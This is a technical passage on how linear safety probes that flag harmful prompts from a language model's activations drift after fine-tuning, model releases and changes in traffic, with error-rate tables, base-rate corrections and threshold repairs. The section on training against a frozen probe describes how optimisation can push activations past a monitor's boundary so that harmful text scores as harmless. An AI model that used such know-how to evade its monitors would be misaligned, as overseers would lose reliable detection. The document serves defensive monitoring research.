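Released models differ from their predecessors in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what moved a probe's scores. Shire and Kim therefore made their own updates by fine-tuning one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, with LoRA on three datasets. Alpaca is a general collection of instructions and answers. HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF are safety datasets, used to train models to respond harmlessly. They measured the effect of each dataset after 25, 100 and 400 training steps, which gives nine updated models. Before any training, each LoRA add-on left the activations exactly unchanged, so any later difference came from the training.

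Damage here means the average, over 17 layers, of |ln(FPR/1%)|, where FPR is the false positive rate and 1% is its target. A tenfold rise in false positives therefore counts the same as a tenfold fall. Fine-tuning on the safety datasets did 5.4 to 7.0 times as much damage as the same number of steps on Alpaca. Because the measure is logarithmic, the gap in actual false positives is wider than these ratios suggest. After 25 steps, the FPR was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF. At the worst layers, it was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca, 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 times with HH-harmless.

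The other columns in this table are for layer 12, where the probe worked best on the original model. The lengths and angles describe the average shift of the benign prompts.

| Dataset | Steps | Damage relative to Alpaca | Length of d | cos θ | Length × cos θ | Change in TPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +3.9 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3.4 |
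| Alpaca | 400 | 1 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +2.9 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 6.5 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 | +37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.3 | +22.0 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 5.4 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 | +21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 5.8 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | +27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 5.6 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 | +10.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 5.5 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 | +19.0 |

Every shift was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. The largest cosine, 0.059, corresponds to an angle of 86.6°. But the shifts were so long that even their small components in that direction moved the scores a lot. A length of 51 in 4,096 coordinates means that a typical coordinate moved by about 0.8 of its standard deviation.

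The same probes scored all nine models, so by w · d = |w| × |d| × cos θ, the average benign score should move in proportion to |d| × cos θ. Among the six safety runs, the TPR rose more whenever this product was larger, and it rose least in the three Alpaca runs, where the product is almost zero. The shift was measured on benign prompts and the TPR on harmful ones, so the match suggests that both classes moved together.

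The difference in cosine matters more than the difference in length. After 25 steps, the PKU-SafeRLHF shift was less than twice as long as the Alpaca shift, but its cosine was about 30 times as large. The Alpaca cosines are smaller than most random directions would give, while those for the safety datasets are larger than at least 93% of random directions. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing benign prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side, but say they have not demonstrated the cause.

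Some work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of separate features, makes the interpretation more plausible. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that a dictionary built on a base model still describes the chat model's activations, but that the features switch on in different patterns. Some of the base model's features come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model and help produce its refusals. If a probe puts weight on such features, training a model to refuse would change the probe's scores, though this doesn't explain why scores on benign prompts moved too.

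On all three datasets, the damage was greatest after 25 steps, not after longer training as Shire and Kim had predicted. The shifts were also largest at 25 steps. A developer therefore can't assume that a short fine-tune is safe.

The ranking worsened only slightly in most of these runs. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.009. The largest was 0.047, after 25 steps on HH-harmless, which is just within the 0.05 limit that Shire and Kim use.

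Overlap with the test data and a lack of repeated runs weaken the experiment. The HH-harmless conversations contained 55 test prompts after 25 steps and 763 after 400 steps. HH-harmless still did more damage than Alpaca after Shire and Kim removed the overlapping prompts, but the comparison between PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca is more reliable because neither dataset had any exact overlap. Any of the three datasets could still contain paraphrases of test prompts, and Shire and Kim have no current record that limits how many. They also used only one model and fine-tuned it once on each dataset, with one random seed. Their reported intervals come from re-splitting the benign prompts and don't include the variation between training runs. The difference between safety data and general data is large enough that it may well appear again in repeated runs, but the exact ratios will probably change.

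### Training against a frozen probe

The LoRA experiment did not use the probe in training. A developer can also train a model using a probe's score, by rewarding the model for producing text that the probe scores as harmless. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried this on instruction-tuned models with no working refusal mechanism. A penalty kept each model close to its original behaviour.

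When the probe stayed frozen, the models still produced mostly harmful text. Training had moved the activations across the probe's fixed boundary, but they still linearly encoded the distinction between harmful and harmless text. This is the common shift again, this time produced by optimisation. A linear probe's score falls fastest directly against w, whatever the input. A shift in that direction changes the scores as much as a shift twenty times as long that has a cosine of 0.05 with it. Training can therefore lower the scores by shifting the activations slightly, without making the text any less harmful.

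When the researchers retrained the probe during fine-tuning, whether from its previous state or from scratch at every step, harmful answers fell substantially. Shifting all the activations in the same direction no longer helped, because each new probe had a new boundary. A freshly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer of the resulting models.

The result is the clearest case of an update shifting activations so that a probe misses them, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary updates do this, since most developers do not train against the probe they deploy. It matters most for a team that uses the same probe in training and in deployment. After such training, a low score from the original probe is weak evidence that the text is harmless.

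### Why rotation angles mislead

Tsatsos found no clear relation between how far a model's safety direction rotated and how much the frozen probe's AUROC changed. He defined the safety direction as a model's average activations on unsafe prompts minus its average activations on safe ones, and measured the angle between the directions in the four base models and those in their successors. Distillation rotated the direction by 30° to 35° and instruction tuning by 17° to 34°, but the probe's AUROC on the same prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

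Part of the explanation is that most of the rotation doesn't affect the probe's scores. If the two classes were equal, round clouds of points and a rotation by θ were the only change, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the best separation possible on the new model. This predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that some of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights. This finding is tentative because it covers only four model families, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

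AUROC is also not very sensitive near the top of its range. In the running example, if a 30° rotation lowered the harmful mean by the full predicted share, from 3 to 2.6, and left the benign scores unchanged, AUROC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.967, while the FNR would rise from 25% to 39%.

A more basic problem is that measuring how far the safety direction has rotated doesn't show whether the threshold T is still valid. The direction is the difference between two averages, so a shift common to all prompts cancels out in the subtraction. Multiplying all activations by α changes the length of the difference but doesn't turn it. Both changes move scores while preserving their order, and both leave the angle at exactly 0°, so T can become invalid even when a developer finds no rotation.

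A large angle isn't specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every family. The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by the base model's standard deviation before comparing directions. With raw activations, where a few very large coordinates dominate, the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 (51°) to 0.99 (8°) depending on which prompts were averaged.

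*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also uses angles to measure the effect of fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning on harmful data turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4°, and that a defence reduced this to 20.4°. These angles may be a fair measure of how much the models changed internally, but a frozen probe does not necessarily fail at such angles. After harmful fine-tuning in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a frozen probe still ranked prompts usefully, and moving its threshold recovered part of its accuracy. The two studies did not test the same models, so nobody knows how far the direction had turned in the second.

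A changed direction does sometimes come with a loss of function. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar in base and post-trained models, and could be transferred from one to the other. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had little effect when they used it to steer the post-trained model. Steering is a harder test than probing, because the direction has to change the model's behaviour, not just correlate with it. Still, post-training deliberately changes refusal, and a probe for such a behaviour may well rank examples less accurately as well as need a new threshold.

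## Changed base rates and changed traffic

A probe's results can change even when the model doesn't, because users send different prompts. The base rate, which is the share of prompts that are harmful, may rise or fall. The kinds of prompt within each class may also change, for example when harmless users ask about new topics or attackers switch methods. A new release can attract new users and cause both changes at once, so a developer who sees more flags after an update can't assume that the new model caused them.

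### When only the base rate changes

TPR is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and FPR is the share of benign prompts that it flags, so sending the probe more harmful prompts of the same kinds as before changes neither. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) define label shift as a change in the mix of classes that leaves the distribution of inputs within each class the same. They prove that a fixed classifier's error rates within each class don't change under label shift, because its output depends on the class only through the input. AUROC also stays the same, because it measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a benign one, regardless of how many there are of each.

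Precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, does change. If π is the base rate,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The probe in the running example has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%. For every 100,000 prompts, it gives these results:

| Base rate | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,750 | 1,250 | 950 | 80% |
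| 1% | 750 | 250 | 990 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 75 | 25 | 999 | 7% |

Four in five flagged prompts are harmful at a base rate of 5%, but only one in 14 at 0.1%. The probe's operating point is the same in every row, but a reviewer reading the flagged prompts could easily conclude that the probe had got worse. A rising base rate makes the probe look better because precision improves, but the number of harmful prompts it misses grows in proportion to the number sent.

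The best threshold also depends on the base rate. When harmful prompts become more common, the developer should accept more false alarms to catch them. Suppose missing a harmful prompt is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then flag any prompt whose odds of being harmful are above 1 to 10. In the running example, this rule puts the threshold at 2.26 when 1% of prompts are harmful, close to the T of 2.326. If the base rate rises to 5%, the best threshold falls to 1.71, where the probe catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of benign ones.

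### Correcting the probabilities

A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts gives probabilities that are right only for traffic with the same mix. In the running example, a prompt that scores exactly T gets a probability of 92%. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the true probability is 11%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. For two classes, it is simplest in terms of log-odds:

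ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Here p is the probe's output probability, π is the base rate in its training data, π′ is the new base rate and p′ is the corrected probability. In logistic regression, ln(p/(1 − p)) is the score s, so the correction adds the same constant to every score. If the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the constant is −4.6.

The added constant can change the probe's decisions. If a team flags every prompt with a probability of at least 50%, the correction raises the effective threshold in the running example from 1.5 to 3.03. The FPR then falls from 6.7% to 0.12%, and the TPR from 93% to 49%. To correct the probabilities without changing which prompts it flags, the team has to move its cut-off by the same constant.

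The formula needs the new base rate, which a developer rarely knows. Under label shift, the share of traffic that the probe flags is enough to estimate it:

π′ = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the example's probe starts flagging 4.7% of traffic, the estimated base rate is (4.7 − 1)/(75 − 1), or 5%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and prove that the estimates converge to the true base rates as the samples grow.

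When harmful prompts are rare, however, small errors in the FPR cause large errors in the estimated base rate. If the probe flags 1.74% of traffic, a true FPR of 0.5% implies a base rate of 1.7%, while a true FPR of 1.7% implies a base rate of 0.05%. Both FPRs are plausible for a threshold set from 1,000 benign prompts.

Saerens and colleagues propose estimating the new base rate from the model's probabilities instead of a count of flags. Their method, an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts from the training base rate, corrects every probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it with a neural network trained on artificial data with equal classes. When the true base rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, and the method based on counting classifications estimated 18.1%.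 Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while correcting with the true base rate gave 94.0%. These are good results, but 10% was the lowest base rate in that experiment, and an error of the same size would be almost five times a base rate of 1%.

EM also works best when the probabilities are already accurate. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested it on Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability. They resampled labelled test sets so that only the class frequencies changed. Jev had no training base rate for these tasks, so they used its average predictions on a separate set instead. EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where its ECE was worst beforehand. It made no significant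 difference on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

All of these methods assume that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. A probe's inputs are activations, so a model update breaks this assumption even if users send exactly the same prompts. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that more than the class frequencies may change in real deployments.

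### Thresholds that follow the number of flags

A change in the base rate does change the TPR if the threshold T depends on the traffic. For example, a team with a fixed number of reviewers might adjust T to keep the share of flagged prompts constant.

In the running example, at a base rate of 1%, the probe flags 1.74% of all traffic. If the base rate rises to 5% and T stays the same, the flagged share rises to 4.7% and the TPR is still 75%. The team should lower T when the base rate rises, but to hold the flagged share at 1.74% it has to raise T from 2.33 to about 3.41. The TPR then falls to 34% and the FPR to 0.03%. In every 100,000 prompts, 5,000 are harmful, and the probe now misses about 3,300 of them instead of 1,250.

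If a team flags 1.74% of its traffic and 5% of that traffic is harmful, even a perfect probe catches at most 1.74/5, or 35%, of the harmful prompts. At a base rate of 25%, the limit is 7%.

The same problem affects one way of repairing a threshold after an update, which Shire and Kim call quantile transfer. They score 1,000 unlabelled prompts from traffic before the update and find T's rank among the scores. They then score 1,000 prompts from after the update and put the new threshold at the same rank. If T was just below the fourteenth-highest score in the first sample, the new threshold goes just below the fourteenth-highest in the second. The method needs no labels and works well when the traffic has not changed. In that case, if the update has shifted or stretched all the scores without changing their order, the same prompts end up above the threshold.

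When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, quantile transfer gave an FPR between 0.98 and 1.09 times the 1% target. When Shire and Kim raised the post-update share of harmful traffic to 5%, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target. On seven pairs of models tested with the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, the probes' TPR fell from 37–42% before the updates to 20.5–22.9%. With 25% harmful traffic, the TPR was 5% or less on all seven pairs.

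These figures are close to the arithmetic limit. A probe with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 40% flags about 1.4% of traffic at a base rate of 1%. If the threshold is re-set to keep that share fixed, the TPR can't exceed about 28% at a base rate of 5%, or 5.6% at 25%. Most of the lost detection therefore comes from keeping the flagged share fixed, and any team that used this rule could expect a similar loss. Re-setting T on prompts known to be benign avoids the problem, because the base rate doesn't affect their scores.

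### Accuracy on a video benchmark

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, report that an old threshold failed badly on a new benchmark, and they attribute the gain from repairing the threshold to the difference in base rate. They trained a linear probe on the activations of a video question-answering model to predict whether the footage shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer the question. If it does, the clip counts as "ready". They then applied the probe, with the same model and threshold, to a different benchmark. About 69% of the training clips were ready, compared with 13% in the new benchmark.

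The probe's AUROC on the new benchmark was 0.748, not far below the 0.832 of a probe trained on that benchmark, but its accuracy at the old threshold was only 13.8%. Choosing a new threshold with labels from eight of the benchmark's videos raised accuracy to 86.5%. Each video supplied about 90 labelled clips on average, so this took several hundred labels.

The recovery is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not ready" would be right 86.9% of the time, while the best possible threshold gave 86.8% accuracy. Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the new threshold mainly stops the probe from calling almost everything ready. Similarly, a harmful-request probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of prompts are harmful.

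They attribute the gain entirely to the base rate, because it appeared only on test sets whose base rate differed from the balanced data used to build the probe. But a changed base rate alone can't explain the failure. The probe called 99.28% of the new clips ready. Even if it was right about every ready clip, it must also have called more than 99% of the others ready. Logistic regression normally makes the average probability on the training data match the share of positives, which was about 69%. With fewer ready clips and no other change, the average should have fallen, but it rose to 94%. Scores must therefore have risen within the classes, presumably because the new benchmark has different footage, questions and criteria for readiness. The low base rate then made the errors look worse, because a probe that calls everything ready has an accuracy equal to the base rate.

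### New kinds of prompt within each class

A threshold set on one kind of benign prompt can give a very different FPR on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four chat models. Four of the detectors, including a linear probe, use the model's internals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and ran the detectors on real users' prompts from WildChat. The FPR on WildChat was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The linear probe flagged between 15% and 26% of the WildChat prompts, depending on the model.

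A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance would rarely push the true rate above about 9%. The linear probe's benign training data included other Dolly prompts, which would make it score Dolly prompts unusually low and probably explains part of the gap. The WildChat prompts had automatic labels, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

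When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the FPR came close to 5%, but the linear probe caught fewer attacks. Averaged over 12 families of jailbreak, its detection rate fell from between 77% and 95% with the Dolly thresholds to between 40% and 71%. Much of its earlier performance had depended on an FPR several times higher than intended.

Results differ widely between families, which the averages don't show. On one set of 850 jailbreak prompts, a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, had an AUROC of 0.940 on Llama-2 but caught only 11.2% of the attacks. The linear probe on Llama-2 also failed this way on a related set of 500 prompts, where it had an AUROC of 0.882 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks.

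If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 94% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts would miss them all. MTK came close to this on the set of 500. Its TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so nearly the whole family scored just below the threshold. If attackers switch to a family like this, a probe's overall TPR can fall sharply while the model and T stay the same.

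New prompts can also be hard to rank. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on a broad mix of obviously harmful and ordinary requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that use dangerous-sounding words. Schwarz then applied them unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For instance, analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation involves much of the same vocabulary as adapting it for an attack. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

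On these pairs, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86, so a new threshold could not solve the problem. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using other pairs from the same set, the average of the FPR and the FNR was between 23% and 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite trade-off, flagging no more than 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The activations contained the information that the broadly trained classifiers missed, since classifiers trained on the matched pairs reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs.

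A small group of such users can substantially change the overall FPR. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts and 90% of legitimate prompts about computer attacks. If a release becomes popular with security researchers and their prompts grow from almost nothing to 2% of benign traffic, the overall FPR rises from 1% to 2.8%. By Shire and Kim's rule, the probe has failed closed, even if the new model's activations are identical to the old one's.

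Longer tasks are also more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm, even when the FPR per check is constant, because the probe runs more times. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors for AI agents, which can take many steps to complete one task. If each of n checks on a safe task has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, 10 checks give at least one false alarm on 9.6% of safe tasks, and 20 checks do so on 18%.

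Gao allowed for this by setting thresholds for whole tasks, with ten attempts at each, but the thresholds did not carry over to new tasks. In a test of whether an agent would fall for prompt injections, two monitors set to a false alarm rate of 10% of tasks raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0%, even though the underlying model had not changed.

### When the model and the traffic change together

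Suppose the probe in the running example flags 1.74% of traffic before a release and 4.7% afterwards. The base rate may have risen from 1% to 5% while the scores stayed where they were. The TPR is then still 75%, and 80% of the flagged prompts are harmful. Or the base rate may still be 1%, and the new model may have moved every score up by about 0.56. The TPR is then 89% and the FPR 3.9%, and only 19% of the flagged prompts are harmful. The flagged share is the same in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. Applying Lipton and colleagues' formula to the second case wrongly gives a base rate of 5%.

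The two changes can also cancel out in the flag rate. If the base rate rises from 1% to 5% while the update lowers every score by 1.08, the probe still flags 1.74% of traffic, even though its TPR has fallen from 75% to 34%.

Shire and Kim avoid most of this confusion by running the same prompts through the old and new models, which keeps the base rate and topics fixed. However, in three of the nine updates in the second part of their study, the text wrapped around each prompt changed along with the weights. The only two updates in that part that failed closed were among these three, so the new format may have caused some or all of the damage.

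A developer needs to run both models on both sets of prompts to fully separate the effect of the update from the effect of the change in traffic. Running the old prompts through both models measures the effect of the update on familiar traffic, and running both sets of prompts through the old model measures the effect of the change in traffic. Comparing the old model on old prompts with the new model on new prompts measures only the combined effect. The developer therefore needs access to the old model after the release. The new prompts also need labels, because without them the developer can count flags but can't tell which are false alarms.

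## Measured error rates at old thresholds after model updates

In their main experiment, Shire and Kim measured how 16 public model updates changed the error rates of frozen probes. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then ran the same prompts through the new one. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the other 14 on one, giving 18 update-dataset pairs, which they call cells.

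The probe failed closed in ten of the 18 cells, meaning its false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled. It failed open in one cell, where the FPR fell to about one-eighteenth of its old value. In the other seven, the FPR stayed between half and double its old value. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every cell.

### How the experiment worked

The first part of the study covers seven updates of base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Six turn a base model into its developer's chat version, starting from OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B v0.1, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The seventh goes from the base Llama-3-8B to the base Llama-3.1-8B. Shire and Kim trained and tested the probes on the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, and repeated this for the Mistral and Llama-3 chat updates on a second one, WildGuardMix. Every model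 in this part received the prompt as plain text, without a chat format.

The second part covers nine updates, eight of which start from a model that already follows instructions. Four are new releases of chat models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. The other five are single training steps for OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, two model families whose developers publish intermediate versions. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The next is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. This part uses only WildGuardMix, and every chat model received prompts in its own chat format.

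For each old model, Shire and Kim trained five probes, leaving a different random fifth of the training prompts out each time. They randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times, each time using one part to set the threshold T and the other to measure the FPR on the old and new models. For each probe and split, they divided the new FPR by the old one, and they reported the average ratio. Because both rates use the same threshold and the same prompts, much of the random variation in T cancels out.

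Hardware differences did not cause these changes. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model with identical weights on two types of GPU, and the ratio stayed between 0.999 and 1.003 at all 17 layers they checked.

These ten cells show the range of results:

| Update | Dataset | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
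| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
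| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC rose in six of the ten cells that failed closed, so a team that relied on it would have concluded that the probe had improved slightly. Between the two Llama base models, AUROC fell by only 0.0002 while the FPR tripled.

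### A large rise in false alarms

The largest change came from turning the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 into its chat version. On Aegis 2.0, the old threshold flagged 1.01% of benign prompts before the update and 15.12% after it. The TPR rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, and AUROC fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112. The table's ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from separate splits, and a split with very few false alarms before the update gives a very large ratio.

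The probe caught about twice as many harmful prompts after the update because it was flagging more of all prompts, harmful or not. If 1% of prompts are harmful, then in every 100,000 prompts the probe now catches about 790 harmful ones instead of 400, while false alarms rise from about 1,000 to 15,000. That is roughly 35 extra false alarms for each extra detection, and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful falls from 28% to 5%. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on the new model, slightly fewer than on the old one.

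How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the probe blocks them by itself, it now refuses about one harmless request in seven, and users will complain within hours. If it passes them to a stronger classifier, that classifier has to read about 11 times as many requests as before, which will raise the computing bill, though users may notice nothing.

The failure also appeared on WildGuardMix, where the false positive rate (FPR) rose by a factor of 9.5. It also occurred when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probes in the first part of the study with small neural networks that read the same activations. The FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine cells, compared with eight for the linear probes.

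### A large rise in missed detections

On the next version of the same chat model, a probe's scores shifted in the opposite direction. Shire and Kim trained new probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and set a new threshold, then applied both to v0.2. On 4,000 harmful test prompts, the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, so the FNR rose from 26% to about 64%. AUROC fell from 0.9776 to 0.9733, a smaller drop than in the previous case.

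The numbers are very close to those in the worked example where every score falls by one standard deviation, which gave a TPR of 37% and an FPR of 0.04%. Here the FPR fell to around 0.055%, or about three of the 6,000 benign test prompts. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few false alarms, but it was between 0.025 and 0.086 in 95% of the splits, far below the limit of 0.5.

A team that looked only at flagged prompts would probably welcome this update, because it would not see the harmful prompts the probe missed. If 1% of prompts are harmful, flags fall from about 1,730 to 420 per 100,000 prompts, and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful rises from 43% to 87%. Reviewers have less to read, and fewer users complain.

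Detection also dropped on a separate set of 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, which are worded similarly to its harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell from 47% to 16%.

The chat format stayed the same in this update, so it can't be the cause. Mistral AI did change the model's configuration, altering how the model encodes each token's position and removing a limit on how far back in the text each layer can look. The base model went through the same two changes between v0.1 and v0.2. In an extra test outside the 18 cells, Shire and Kim found an FPR ratio of 1.01 for that update. The configuration changes are therefore unlikely to explain the failure by themselves, although the extra test used a different dataset, a different layer and no chat format.

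### Which way the errors go

TPR fell in only four of the 18 cells, although people often describe an out-of-date safety probe as one that misses attacks. Of the 11 cells that crossed Shire and Kim's limits, TPR fell in one and rose in the ten that failed closed. The other three falls, of between 1.4 and 4.7 points, were in cells that stayed within the limits.

Safety training may explain part of this pattern. Seven of the ten cells that failed closed are updates from a base model to a chat model, and developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In the LoRA experiment, training on safety data raised the scores of benign prompts much more than general training did. But the FPR also tripled in the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, which are both base models, so changes other than safety training must be able to raise it too.

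The direction of failure also depends on which tokens the probe uses. The results so far come from probes that average activations over many tokens. Shire and Kim repeated the second part of the study with probes that use only the last token of the formatted prompt, which comes after the user's message. With these probes, two more updates failed open, and none failed closed.

| Update | FPR ratio, averaging the user's message | FPR ratio, last token only |
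|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 (open) | 0.045 (open) |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.25 (closed) | 0.495 (open) |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.03 (within) | 0.24 (open) |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 (closed) | 0.53 (within) |

The same Llama update more than doubled one probe's false alarms and halved the other's. The last-token result for Llama only just counts as failing open. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and the strength of the weight penalty for the last-token probes, so the choice of token may not explain the whole difference. Still, it would be a mistake to treat ten to one as the usual balance between false alarms and missed detections, or to guess the direction of the change from the update's name.

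### A 5% target instead of 1%

Some developers can tolerate more false alarms, so Shire and Kim also set thresholds at a 5% FPR. Five cells then failed closed, one failed open and 12 stayed within the limits. The cell that failed open was again the Mistral chat update, whose FPR fell to about one-ninth of its old value.

The looser threshold looks safer partly because the comparison uses ratios. A 5% threshold is closer to the center of the benign scores, so the same shift multiplies the FPR by less. In the running example, where benign scores follow N(0,1), an upward shift of 0.5 raises a 1% FPR to 3.4%, a factor of 3.4. The same shift raises a 5% FPR to 12.6%, a factor of only 2.5, but adds about three times as many false alarms as at the 1% threshold.

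The update between the two Llama base models is a real case of this. At the 1% target it failed closed with a ratio of 3.2, which adds about 2 false alarms per 100 benign prompts. At the 5% target the ratio was within the limits at 1.8, but the update added about 4 false alarms per 100. All five cells that moved from "closed" to "within" still had shifts at the 5% target, but their ratios had fallen below the cut-off of 2, from between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target to between 1.6 and 1.8.

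A second test gave the opposite result. A threshold set from 1,000 prompts is slightly off target even before an update, so Shire and Kim checked whether the FPR was clearly further from its target after the update than before. Of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0, only the chat updates of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 showed a clear increase in this error at the 1% target. At the 5% target, all except Qwen2.5 did. The starting threshold is less noisy at 5%, which makes a given error easier to detect, but Shire and Kim found that this doesn't fully account for the difference and say they don't know what does. A developer with a looser target still has to measure the new error rate at that target.

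### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

An average FPR can hide a much larger change for one kind of user. XSTest's harmless prompts are the kind a harmful-request probe is most likely to misclassify. Shire and Kim counted how many each probe flagged before and after the update, at the threshold set for a 1% FPR on ordinary benign prompts.

| Update | Overall FPR ratio | Ratio of flags on XSTest's harmless prompts |
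|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 13.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat | 1.2 | 2.2 |
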